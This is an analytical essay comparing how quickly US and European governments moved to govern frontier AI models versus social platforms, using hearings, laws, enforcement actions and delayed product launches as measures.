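# How quickly governments turned to frontier AI compared with social platforms, and whether it changed when models are released

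## How to measure a government's speed and its hold on release dates

Governments took an interest in frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models of the day, much sooner after its public arrival than they had in social media. In the United States, Mark Zuckerberg founded Facebook on 4 February 2004 and first appeared before Congress 5,179 days later, on 10 April 2018 (WGBH, 2018). OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, testified to a Senate subcommittee 167 days later, on 16 May 2023.

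That ratio, about 31 to 1, probably overstates the difference. Facebook at first admitted only Harvard students and opened in stages to everyone aged 13 and over, according to *Mark Zuckerberg Founds Facebook*, so senators had little reason to ask about it in its earliest years. OpenAI had also released an earlier language model, GPT-3, in 2020, according to *ChatGPT, the generative AI chatbot, is released* (2025). Counting from that release gives about three years, which is still far less than Facebook's fourteen. But a hearing does not oblige a company to hold anything back, and a government could ask questions very quickly without ever delaying a release. Speed and effect on release dates therefore need separate measures.

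### What counts as a release

A social platform is a service, such as Facebook, YouTube or TikTok, that hosts and ranks what its users post. A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest level of general capability when it appears. The models that qualify change quickly. *Certified Safe* (August 2024), a proposal for licensing frontier models in the United States, gave GPT-4, Claude 3 and Gemini 1 as its examples, and none of them would qualify in late 2026.

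A model is released when people outside the developer can first use it. Developers often begin with a limited release, which gives access to a chosen group before the general public or instead of it. If a public release follows, there are two dates to record, and a government may have affected only the later one. Dates can also differ by country, since a company can open a service in one place and keep it closed in another.

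What a government can do after a model's release depends heavily on how outsiders get access to it. A trained model consists largely of its weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine its answers. With a hosted model, the weights stay on servers the developer controls, which receive users' requests and send back answers. To withdraw the model, the developer stops answering requests. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) illustrates how quickly this can happen. The company received a directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June and announced the same day that it was disabling two hosted models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all customers.

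Anyone with a copy of a model's weights and a powerful enough computer can run it without contacting the developer. The developer can delete the download page, and a court can forbid people to use the model, but existing copies will still work. In *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, Solaiman (2023) described six levels of access, from fully closed to fully open. She observed that developers can revoke access to a hosted system, but misuse of a downloaded one is hard to track, and its users can more easily disable safety controls such as content filters. The main physical limit she noted is hardware, because consumer machines are unlikely to be able to run the largest models.

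A developer that hosts a model can withdraw it only while the weights stay secret. Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service first and publish the weights later, but Solaiman records that the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. *Talkin' 'Bout AI Generation* (2023) draws a similar lesson from the leak of a Meta language model, and says many developers prefer hosting partly because a released model is hard to control. Hosted and downloadable models both remain common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 as downloadable and Anthropic's Claude 4 as available through an interface.

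*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) recommends a cautious middle course, in which the developer hosts the model for a few selected customers, fixes or retires it if problems appear, and publishes the weights only after that. Powers that a government uses after launch work well on hosted models but hardly at all on downloaded ones, so a government that wants a say over downloadable weights has to act before they are released.

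### Five dates

To compare a privacy regulator in Europe with a state legislature in America, it helps to record the same events for each. Five are enough:

- First high-level attention: the day a head of government, a minister or a legislature first takes up the technology in public, for instance by questioning a company's chief executive.
- First legal text: the day an official body publishes a text, draft or final, written to govern the technology.
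- First binding duty in force: the day an obligation starts to apply that a court or regulator can enforce with a penalty or an order.
- First enforcement: the day an authority first imposes such a penalty or order.
- First release that had to wait: the launch date of the first product that came out later than its maker intended because of something a government did.

The count starts at the product's public launch, which for frontier AI means 30 November 2022. This start date is a convention, and a different one would change the totals, as the GPT-3 example shows.

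None of these dates is an exact measure. A chief executive's first hearing is easy to find, but legislators may have written letters or questioned junior staff years before. The duties in a law may take effect long after it is adopted, because lawmakers often give companies time to prepare. A law older than the product may cover it from the first day, which makes the interval between launch and binding duty negative. The events may also happen in a different order from the list. Informal pressure can delay a product while the law is still in draft, and a duty can be in force for years without any authority enforcing it or any release waiting for it. For some governments, the entry for a delayed release may stay empty.

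### Four ways to affect a launch

An approval rule forbids launch until an authority agrees, as with new medicines. In 1937 an American firm sold a liquid form of the drug sulfanilamide after testing its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity, and more than 100 people died. *Certified Safe* recounts that Congress responded in 1938 with a law requiring firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. The law gave the Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse, and amendments in 1962 extended this to 180. Under such a rule, the wait depends partly on the product and partly on how long the authority has to decide.

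A disclosure rule lets a company release a model at any time if it publishes certain information or sends it to an authority. Officials may learn a lot from this information, but the rule gives them no control over the release date.

A stop power lets an authority restrict or withdraw a product, usually after launch. The company can release the product without permission but has no assurance that it can keep offering it.

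The remaining way has no legal force. A company keeps a voluntary commitment or agrees to an informal request from officials because it wants to or because it thinks refusing would be unwise. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, an executive order of 2 June 2026, directs agencies to design a voluntary framework of this kind, through which developers could give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The same section states that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement.

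An invented example shows how much the four differ. Suppose a developer has finished its own tests and could open a hosted model to the public on 1 March. Under the approval rule, the authority has 60 days to refuse and uses all of them. Under the voluntary arrangement, the developer agrees to give the government 30 days of access, starting on 1 March.

| Government's means | Earliest lawful launch | Launch in the example |
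|---|---|---|
| Approval rule | The day the authority agrees or its time runs out | 30 April |
| Disclosure rule | 1 March, with the documents ready | 1 March |
| Stop power | 1 March | 1 March, with possible withdrawal later |
| Voluntary commitment or pressure | 1 March | 31 March |

The results depend on the assumptions. If the review took 180 days, approval would come on 28 August, and if the authority refused, there would be no launch date. Approval within a week would delay the launch by no more than a week. Under the disclosure rule, the developer could still lose time if its safety report was unfinished, but it could avoid this by starting the report sooner.

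When a review starts matters as much as how long it lasts. If the developer had given officials access on 30 January, while it was still running its own tests, the 30 days would have ended on 1 March and the voluntary arrangement would not have delayed the release. Approval can also overlap with development. *Certified Safe* proposes a scheme in which the regulator becomes involved before training begins and agrees on the required experiments with the developer during training. A 60-day review therefore does not necessarily delay a release by 60 days, because the delay depends on what the company would have done in that time anyway.

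### Binding in law, delaying in practice

A rule can bind a company without affecting its launch date, as the disclosure rule in the example does. A rule can also be in force but not yet bind anyone. *Certified Safe* pointed out in August 2024 that the only US measures then in place were reporting requirements, and that no existing model was large enough to trigger them.

A government can also delay a release without a binding rule. In June 2026 OpenAI opened its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of trusted partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* says the company did so at the US government's request and planned general availability "in the coming weeks". That month's executive order had expressly declined to authorise compulsory preclearance. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), a law firm's note on the order, called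 the framework voluntary but still advised developers to consider whether their release timelines should allow for the 30 days.

A government's power to stop releases can affect a developer's launch even if officials have never used it, or have used it only on another developer. *US orders Anthropic to shut down Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic's models were withdrawn three days after their launch. Anthropic argued that applying the standard behind the order to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". The company had an obvious interest in saying so. But a developer that has watched a competitor lose a product in its first week may well want reassurance from officials before launching its own. The power would then work rather like an approval rule, but without a deadline or published criteria.

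Companies also delay products for their own reasons, and those delays should not be credited to governments. Altman told the senators in May 2023 that OpenAI had held back GPT-4 for more than six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman calls for increased AI regulation in Senate hearing* (2023). No rule required that delay. OpenAI had also chosen to release an earlier model, GPT-2, in four sizes over nine months in 2019. Even ChatGPT came out well after the underlying technology was in some sense ready. OpenAI (2022) wrote that it had built the chatbot from a series of models that finished training early that year.

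A release therefore "had to wait" only if a government action caused the delay. The best evidence is a statement by the company or the authority that links the delay to that action, preferably with the release date originally planned. However, a company with an unfinished product may find it convenient to blame a regulator. Some cases will stay uncertain. Anthropic says that in the weeks before Fable 5's launch it worked with the US government, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI, a government testing body) and others to look for weaknesses in the model's safeguards. The launch might have come sooner without this work, or the company might have spent the same weeks testing alone.

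### Why earlier may not mean better

The academic literature on technology and law gave reason to expect that governments would come late to AI. It describes a "pacing problem", the claim that law moves more slowly than the technology it is supposed to govern. The legal scholar Gary Marchant (2011) argued in a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* that technologies were developing ever faster while the legal means of overseeing them were "if anything, slowing down". Gridlock stalls legislatures, procedure delays agencies, and courts are slow by habit. As a result, he wrote, obsolete rules govern some problems and no meaningful rules govern others. A US appeals court had made the same complaint about its own position when it decided the Microsoft antitrust case in 2001. It was judging conduct from six years earlier, and it remarked that six years "seems like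 an eternity in the computer industry".

Altman's early hearing does little to refute Marchant's claim. Senators can arrange a hearing in weeks, whereas legislation, binding duties and enforcement must go through the slow procedures he had in mind. The dates of those later steps test his claim, but only partly, because it concerns the speed of law relative to technology. A law that takes two years is quick for legislation, but if developers replace their models every few months, it may describe models that nobody uses any more.

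The other idea casts doubt on whether speed is desirable. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, described what he called the dilemma of control. While a technology is young, people can control it but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, 2018). Studying the technology harder at the start would not be enough to solve this. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, explains that the effects appear only once people use the technology on a large scale and have built it into their economic and social lives.

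On this view, a government that acts 167 days after a launch can still change a great deal but has little idea what to change. Collingridge did not conclude that it should wait. His remedies included keeping several technical options open and preferring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong. Genus and Stirling complain that later writers cite his dilemma far more often than they engage with these remedies.

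Hosted models do fairly well on that last test, at least technically, because a developer can switch one off within hours. Doing so disrupts the people who have come to depend on it. After only three days, Anthropic described Fable 5 as a model "deployed to hundreds of millions of people" and apologised to its customers for the disruption. Models with downloadable weights are easy to control only until the day of release, however little anyone has learned about the harms by then.

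## Social platforms: from legal immunity in 1996 to binding duties

When Facebook opened in 2004, the main American and European rules on its responsibility for users' posts already existed. Congress had passed Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act in February 1996, and the European Union had adopted its e-Commerce Directive in June 2000. Both laws protect companies from lawsuits over what other people post. Their drafters could hardly have had a service like Facebook in mind. In 1996, only 16% of Americans had internet access and Google did not exist, according to *Learning From Section 230*, Brad Carson's March 2026 testimony to a Senate committee as head of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation.

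### What the two laws protect

Congress was reacting to a libel case. Stratton Oakmont, a brokerage firm, sued Prodigy after a user of Prodigy's online message boards accused the firm of fraud. In 1995 a New York court treated Prodigy as the publisher of the message. According to the Congressional Research Service (2019), the court did so because Prodigy controlled its boards, using screening software and "Board Leaders" who removed messages that broke its guidelines. A service that removed nothing would have been in a stronger legal position.

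Section 230 has two main parts. Subsection (c)(1) bars courts from treating a service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Subsection (c)(2) protects a service that in good faith removes material it finds objectionable.

The company usually raises subsection (c)(1) at the start of a lawsuit. The Congressional Research Service's *How Broad A Shield* sets out the three-part test it must meet: the company provides or uses an interactive computer service, the claim rests on information from another provider, and the claim would treat the company as that information's publisher or speaker. If the judge agrees on all three, the claim normally ends before the company has to hand over internal documents or face a jury. The judge doesn't have to decide whether the post was unlawful.

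Courts read this protection broadly from early on. In 1995 an anonymous America Online user posted ads for T-shirts joking about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave the phone number of Kenneth Zeran, who had nothing to do with them. Zeran received a stream of abusive calls and repeatedly asked the company to remove the posts. In 1997 a federal appeals court rejected his claim, ruling that Section 230 protected America Online even though it knew about the posts. The court held that the law bars suits over a publisher's "traditional editorial functions", such as deciding whether to publish or withdraw something, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Section 230* (2024).

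In Europe, notifying the host would have made a difference. Article 14 of the e-Commerce Directive protects a host only if it does not know of the illegal material or removes it quickly after finding out. If Zeran had notified a European host and it had left the posts up, it would have lost this protection, and national law would have decided whether it owed him anything. Courts could also order a host to remove a post even if it owed no damages. Article 15 forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor what users post, so a host that had received no complaint did not have to search for illegal material.

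The American immunity has limits too. It does not cover federal crimes, intellectual property claims or, since 2018, certain sex trafficking claims. A service can also lose it by contributing materially to what makes the content illegal. But neither law covered product launches. A company could open a platform or add a feature without telling anyone, and the immunity gave it less reason to worry about being sued afterwards.

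### Facebook's record in the United States

Congress noticed Facebook long before Mark Zuckerberg first testified in 2018. Chris Kelly, then Facebook's chief privacy officer, appeared before a House subcommittee on 28 June 2006, 875 days after the site's launch, at a hearing about children's safety on social networking sites. If that hearing counts as the first high-level attention, the time from launch to such attention was about 5 times as long for Facebook as for ChatGPT, rather than about 31 times. The same looser test would move the date for AI earlier too, since Greg Brockman, a co-founder of OpenAI, testified to House subcommittees in June 2018, before ChatGPT existed.

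In July 2006 the House voted 410 to 15 for a bill that would have made many schools and libraries block social networking sites. The bill placed no duty on the sites and died in the Senate. Facebook executives testified on privacy to committees of both chambers in July 2010. That month Marc Rotenberg, president of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), urged lawmakers to update federal law. EPIC's *Facebook's 2011 FTC Consent Order* records his complaint that Facebook changed its privacy settings so often that users could hardly control who got their information. By April 2018 Congress had been questioning the company for nearly twelve years without passing a law to govern it. Some senators later said they did not want to repeat that history with AI.

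The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was the first US authority to bind Facebook. It used a much older law, a general ban on deceptive business practices that had covered Facebook from its first day. On 29 November 2011 the FTC announced a settlement of eight charges that the company had broken its privacy promises. In December 2009, for example, Facebook had made users' friend lists public without warning, even for people who had set them to private. Users could also restrict a post to "Friends Only", but apps that their friends used could still access it.

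The FTC's order against Facebook became final on 10 August 2012, according to the agency's case record. That was 3,110 days after Facebook's launch. The order barred the company from misrepresenting its privacy practices and required users' express consent before Facebook overrode their privacy preferences. Facebook also had to cut off access to a deleted account's material within 30 days and run a privacy programme covering new and existing products. Independent auditors had to certify the programme within 180 days and then every two years for 20 years. The deal carried no financial penalty, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *FTC Slaps Facebook's Hand Over Privacy Deception* (2011) noted, but each later violation could cost up to $16,000.

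These terms could do little to delay a new feature. Facebook did not have to show a product to the FTC before launching it. It needed users' consent only for sharing that "materially exceeds the restrictions imposed by a user's privacy setting(s)" (quoted in Hunton Privacy Blog's *Facebook Settles FTC Charges*, 2011). It could therefore immediately release a feature that stayed within existing settings, or one that first asked users to click a button to consent. The privacy programme covered new products, but Facebook ran it, and auditors assessed it as a whole every two years. In January 2013, five months after the order became final, Facebook introduced Graph Search, a tool for searching what one's friends had shared.

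The Cambridge Analytica affair exposed gaps in the order. In 2014 an academic, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz on Facebook to collect data from the people who took it and from their friends, as many as 87 million users. He passed data to Cambridge Analytica, a British consulting firm that later worked on Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The FTC's 2011 complaint had described apps obtaining users' data through their friends in much the same way. Facebook discovered the transfer in 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data, but apparently had no process for checking that it had done so, according to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*. After newspapers reported the story in March 2018, Zuckerberg testified in the Senate on 10 April and in the House the next day. He maintained that Facebook had not violated the 2011 agreement.

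The FTC disagreed, and on 24 July 2019 it announced a penalty of $5 billion. If the 2012 order counts as the first binding duty, this was its first enforcement, more than fifteen years after Facebook's launch. (The 2012 order could also count as the first enforcement itself, since it enforced the general ban on deception.) The new settlement went further than the order by requiring Facebook to carry out and document a privacy review of every new or modified product before introducing it, although Facebook would do the review itself and could launch as soon as it had finished. In May 2023 the FTC proposed barring Meta, Facebook's parent company, from releasing any new product or feature until an outside assessor had confirmed in writing that its privacy programme had no material gaps. Meta went to court to stop the proposal, which would have resembled an approval rule with a private assessor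 in place of a public authority.

State cases over the same events took even longer. New Mexico sued in 2021, and on 21 October 2026 a judge ordered Meta to pay the state $25 billion. The Straits Times' *Meta ordered to pay US$25b to New Mexico* (2026) reports that the jury had found 26 of 29 company statements misleading and counted more than 43 million violations. Meta says it will appeal, so the case may well still be open fifteen years after the FTC's final order.

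### Binding duties

Other governments began writing rules specifically for platforms in the late 2010s. The table shows when each law's main duties first applied to large platforms.

| Law | In force | Years after Facebook's launch | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| NetzDG (Germany) | 1 January 2018 | 13.9 | Remove manifestly unlawful posts within 24 hours of a complaint |
| General Data Protection Regulation, GDPR (EU) | 25 May 2018 | 14.3 | Have a legal basis for using personal data, and assess high-risk uses beforehand |
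| Digital Services Act, DSA (EU) | August 2023 | 19.6 | Assess and reduce the risks a very large service creates |
| Online Safety Act (UK) | 17 March 2025 | 21.1 | Assess the risk of illegal content and act on it |
| Social media minimum age (Australia) | 10 December 2025 | 21.8 | Take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from having accounts |
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (US) | 19 May 2026 | 22.3 | Remove intimate images posted without consent within 48 hours of a valid request |

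The third column depends on the choice of Facebook as the starting point. Counted from 2017, when TikTok became available outside China, the DSA took about six years. Even so, it is hard to find a starting point that makes these laws look fast. The European Commission published its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), the draft of the DSA, in December 2020, and the duties began to apply to the first 19 very large platforms and search engines in August 2023. The British government set out its plans in April 2019, almost six years before the first safety duties took effect. Congress gave platforms a year to prepare for the removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which also covers images made with AI.

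The first penalties were mostly small. German authorities fined Facebook €2 million in July 2019 for incomplete reporting of complaints under the NetzDG, which the DSA has since largely replaced. In October 2025 the British regulator, Ofcom, issued its first fine under the Online Safety Act, charging the message board 4chan £20,000 for ignoring its requests for information. The Commission imposed its first fine under the DSA in December 2025, €120 million on X, formerly Twitter. In Australia, where fines can reach A$49.5 million, a minister has said the government will sue Facebook and TikTok for alleged breaches of the age limit, according to The Straits Times.

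Unlike the other five, the GDPR is not specific to platforms, and privacy regulators have since applied it to AI services as well. None of the six requires approval before a service launches, and most of the duties concern posts, accounts or data on services already running.

### Lawsuits and Congress in 2026

The United States still has no general duty of care, which would require platforms to take reasonable steps to protect users from harm. In June 2026 the House passed a package of children's safety bills by 267 votes to 117, but the package omitted the duty of care that senators call essential (Stanciuc, 2026, *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). In mid-November senators still hoped to use the annual defence bill to pass online safety legislation (Mollenkamp, 2026, *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*).

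The courts have moved further. Section 230 shields platforms from claims about users' posts, so lawyers for young users have instead sued over design features such as endless scrolling and push notifications. In February 2024 the Congressional Research Service described the results of such claims as mixed, but two years later juries were accepting them. In Los Angeles a jury found Meta and Google liable for harming the mental health of a young woman who said she had become addicted to their platforms as a child. A judge refused to overturn the $6 million verdict, as Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reported, and both companies have appealed.

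New Mexico won a separate case against Meta over harm to children, and a jury set a penalty of $375 million in March 2026. In August the judge ordered Meta to pay a further $567 million and to limit under-18s to 90 hours a month, according to ABC News' *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies* (2026). That month Meta also settled with 52 state and territorial attorneys general for up to $17.1 billion, while denying their allegations. About $5 billion of this depends on TikTok, YouTube and Snap coming under equivalent obligations, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). Under the settlement, Meta must let teenagers switch to a chronological feed and, within a year, be able to tell children, teenagers and adults apart. By default, teenagers get two hours a day and no access between midnight and 6 a.m., and only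 a parent can lift either limit, according to Ruwitch's *Meta, states agree to $17 billion settlement in child safety trial* (2026).

The states obtained these substantial changes to Instagram and Facebook without new federal legislation. But the changes came more than twenty years after Facebook's launch, and they apply to services that hundreds of millions of people already use.

### For and against light treatment

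On 18 March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing to mark Section 230's thirtieth anniversary (LaCasse, *Section 230 at 30*). Several senators suggested amendments, including one that would remove immunity from platforms that fail to meet a duty of care. The committee's chairman, Ted Cruz, opposed full repeal because he expected it would lead platforms to censor more to avoid lawsuits.

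His worry is the main free-speech argument for the law. A platform that can be sued over what it leaves up, but faces little risk over what it takes down, has good reason to delete anything doubtful. In the Prodigy case, Stratton Oakmont later turned out to have committed widespread fraud, as the R Street Institute's *Lawmakers "Move Fast and Break Things" when Regulating Social Media* points out, so a more cautious Prodigy would have deleted a warning that was broadly true. The think tank adds that much of what people object to online is protected by the First Amendment and would stay lawful after repeal. It also argues that age limits threaten anonymity, since the most accurate age checks reveal who a person is.

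Another argument for immunity is that it protects innovation. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, notes that YouTube's users upload at least 400 hours of video a minute, far more than anyone could vet in advance, and claims that without Section 230 the legal risk would deter any entrepreneur from starting such a service. Daphne Keller of Stanford Law School told the senators that today's giants could survive the legal costs of repeal but their smaller rivals could not. This seems right, but it supports protecting small services more than it supports protecting Meta, and legislators can separate the two by size. The DSA, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.

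Carson gave the senators two alternative arguments against the immunity in Section 230. The first was that subsection (c)(2) would have been enough to solve the Prodigy problem, and Congress should have left judges to decide liability for users' posts case by case. The second was that the statute was defensible, but the court in Zeran's case read it too broadly. Before 1996, a distributor such as a bookseller could be liable for material it knew about, but the court extended the immunity to services that knew about such material and did nothing. Carson argued that in either case families whose children were harmed could not get a hearing, and that Congress found the immunity nearly impossible to amend once an industry had grown up around it.

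The first version may be too simple. The New York court held Prodigy liable as the publisher of a message it had left up. Subsection (c)(1) rules out that liability, whereas (c)(2) protects the decision to remove something. The second version is stronger, and Europe provides a partial test of it, because the e-Commerce Directive made a host's liability depend on what it knew, in the way Carson has in mind. American platforms grew under that rule for two decades. But they had started at home under the broader immunity, so their success in Europe cannot show that they would have started without it. The European rule also has a drawback that the court in Zeran's case foresaw. A host that risks liability after every complaint will tend to delete the post without checking whether the complaint is justified.

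### Launches that waited

No law in the table requires an authority's permission, but some platform products came out late because of governments. An early case is Moments, a Facebook app that used facial recognition to group photos by the people in them. Facebook released it in the United States in June 2015 but held it back in Europe. Richard Allan, the company's head of policy there, said that regulators wanted users to opt in to facial recognition and that Facebook had not yet built a way to do so. Europeans got the app in May 2016, without the facial recognition. The first such delay therefore came no later than eleven years after Facebook's own launch.

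Facebook's dating service is better evidence, because the original date is public. The company planned to open it in the EU on 13 February 2020. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, its lead regulator under the GDPR, said it had first heard of this on 3 February and had received no assessment of the privacy risks. Its inspectors went to Facebook's Dublin office on 10 February to collect documents, and the company postponed the launch. The service opened in October. The regulator plainly caused the postponement, but it is harder to say how much of the eight-month delay came from its questions and how much from Facebook's own timetable.

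Meta, then called Facebook, never released the version of Instagram it was developing for children under 13. The plan became public in March 2021, and in May, 44 attorneys general asked the company to drop it. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, announced a pause on 27 September, two weeks after the *Wall Street Journal* began publishing the company's internal research on teenagers' mental health and three days before a Senate hearing on the subject. No authority had ordered the pause. Political pressure and press coverage probably both contributed, and the company might have continued if it had faced only one of them.

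In 2023 Meta delayed the EU launch of Threads, its rival to Twitter, because of a law that did not yet apply to it. Threads launched in the United States, Britain and many other countries on 5 July and in the EU on 14 December, 162 days later, although no regulator had forbidden an earlier EU launch. Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, attributed the delay to the complexity of complying with laws due to take effect the following year. He was apparently referring to the Digital Markets Act, which restricts how the largest technology companies combine personal data from different services, and Threads relied on people's Instagram accounts. The British launch makes his explanation more believable, since it shows that Meta had a finished product and was willing to offer it under other strict privacy rules.

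In April 2024 TikTok went ahead with launching TikTok Lite, a version of its app with a rewards programme for adults, in France and Spain. *European Commission opens proceedings against TikTok* (Lacourt, 2024) describes how users earned points for watching videos, liking posts or inviting friends, and could exchange them for vouchers and gift cards. The launch was already subject to the DSA, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2022/2065 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022). Article 34 requires very large platforms to assess the risks of their services every year and before "deploying functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on those risks.

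On 17 April the Commission asked TikTok to produce the assessment within 24 hours. TikTok missed that deadline and an extended one. On 22 April the Commission opened formal proceedings. It said it suspected the programme could be addictive, especially for children, because it doubted that TikTok checked ages effectively. It also said it intended to suspend the programme, and gave TikTok until 24 April to respond. The suspension would have lasted 60 days and been renewable, according to Agence Europe's *TikTok lambasted for second time by EU*. TikTok could also have been fined up to 1% of its annual turnover for failing to reply, as Euronews (2024) reported, and up to 6% for breaking the act.

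TikTok itself suspended the TikTok Lite Rewards programme on 24 April, a week after the first request. On 5 August the European Commission accepted its commitments to withdraw the programme permanently from the EU and not to launch another that would circumvent the withdrawal. The commitments are binding, so breaking them would breach the DSA. The Commission's *TikTok commits to permanently withdraw TikTok Lite Rewards programme from the EU* (2024) reports that the case closed 105 days after it opened and was the first to be closed under the act.

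This was very quick for a regulator, but TikTok had already launched the programme. Article 34 requires a platform to complete an assessment before a launch. The platform must then send the report to the European Commission and its national regulator without undue delay, but it can go ahead without waiting for an answer. This gives the Commission less control over launches than is sometimes assumed. PPC Land's *Systemic risk*, for example, argues that Article 34 turns a product launch into "a regulatory event". If TikTok had written a thorough report in March, it could lawfully have launched on the same day in April, and the Commission would have had to argue that the report or the safeguards were inadequate. The case was easy because there was no report. The programme was also easy to withdraw because it was new, ran in only two EU countries, and was not needed for the rest of the app to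 work.

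## The US Congress: from the May 2023 Senate hearing to the bills of 2026

American senators had social media in mind when they turned to AI. On 16 May 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman; Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of the technology behind chatbots; and Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer. The chairman, the Connecticut Democrat Richard Blumenthal, said that "Congress failed to meet the moment on social media" and that it had an obligation to act on AI before its risks became real. Courthouse News' *Senate grills leader at ChatGPT outfit on risks of AI proliferation* notes that the comparison had already come up in March, when the MIT researcher Aleksander Mądry told a House committee he hoped the country would not handle AI the way it had handled social media.

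### What the witnesses wanted

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses what rules they would write. Altman said he would create an agency that would license any AI effort above a certain scale of capabilities and could revoke the licence. The agency would set safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape its developer's control, and independent experts would audit whether companies met those standards. Marcus wanted a safety review before widespread deployment, like the one for new medicines, and an agency that could recall products afterwards.

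Marcus was describing an approval rule. Altman's plan might have affected release dates less. Altman didn't settle whether a licence would cover a company or a single model, and if it covered a company, one that was already licensed might have been able to launch its next model without further delay.

Montgomery disagreed with both. When Senator Lindsey Graham asked whether the country needed a new agency, she said she didn't think so. IBM wanted Congress to build on existing regulators and regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, not the technology itself. Under that approach, a bank might have to assess a chatbot before using it to judge loan applications, but the chatbot's developer could release it at any time.

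Both companies' positions suited their businesses. OpenAI was ahead of most rivals and could afford a licence, while IBM sold AI tools to other firms and would have gained little from an agency that licensed models. Altman asked Congress to spare smaller companies and open-source projects, which partly answers the objection that licensing protects incumbents. That exemption wouldn't help a smaller company trying to build its own frontier model.

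Dick Durbin, who chaired the full committee, welcomed the bipartisan mood but doubted that Congress could keep up. Courthouse News quoted him as saying that the Senate was created "to slow things down".

### Why the first proposals stalled

Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley of Missouri, published a licensing framework on 8 September 2023, 115 days after the hearing. Companies developing sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, would have to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would need to test models before deployment, manage risks and report harmful incidents. The senators also wanted to make clear that Section 230 did not protect AI companies from lawsuits. The framework was a one-page outline, and Congress never voted on it.

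The two senators had put the Section 230 part into a short bill in June 2023. In December Hawley asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block, and Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, objected.

Separately, the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, held nine "AI Insight Forums" from September to December 2023, which were closed to the press. Altman, Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and other executives attended the first one with labour and civil rights leaders. Schumer asked whether the government should play a role in regulating AI, and everyone raised a hand. The show of hands is limited evidence of agreement, since Altman and Montgomery could both have raised a hand in May while disagreeing about whether any release should wait.

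Schumer and three colleagues published a roadmap on 15 May 2024, almost a year after the hearing. It called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-military AI research. It left regulatory questions to the committees and proposed no licensing agency. The forums had probably educated many senators, but they had also used up much of the time before the 2024 election.

Some narrower bills got further. In July 2024 the Senate Commerce Committee approved one to authorise the US AI Safety Institute, the government's new testing body, and another to set up a certification regime for some AI systems. Neither became law. Cruz took over the committee in January 2025. *US Senate hearing gives a preview of AI on Cruz control*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, found that he now seemed to oppose all such interventions. He said the "busy-body bureaucracy"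 they would create was a wolf in sheep's clothing.

The idea of licensing partly survived. In December 2024 Senator Mitt Romney and colleagues introduced S. 5616, a bill to create an AI Safety Review Office to oversee frontier models, about two weeks before that Congress ended and all its unfinished bills lapsed. In September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal proposed requiring developers of advanced systems to take part in a federal evaluation programme before deployment, with fines of at least $1 million a day for those that refused. Their bill did not make deployment depend on passing the tests.

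By then Altman had changed his position. At a hearing chaired by Cruz in May 2025, Altman said that requiring government approval before releases would be disastrous for America's lead in AI. Licensing had therefore lost its main corporate advocate, and the chairman of the relevant Senate committee opposed even milder measures. Those two changes probably explain more of the stall than the complexity of the subject, which had not stopped senators from writing bills.

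### Disclosure in the House bills

Congress took a renewed interest in AI in 2026. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, dates a shift in the wider debate to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which had an unprecedented ability to carry out and defend against cyberattacks. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, reports that members had introduced dozens of AI bills in the two chambers by September. Only a few concern when a company can release a model.

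Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June. It covered much besides frontier models. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million would have to publish a framework explaining how they judge and manage catastrophic risk, and could pay up to $1 million a day for violations. These duties would not require them to delay the release of a finished model. The draft would also give a permanent legal basis to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the current name of the government's testing body, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

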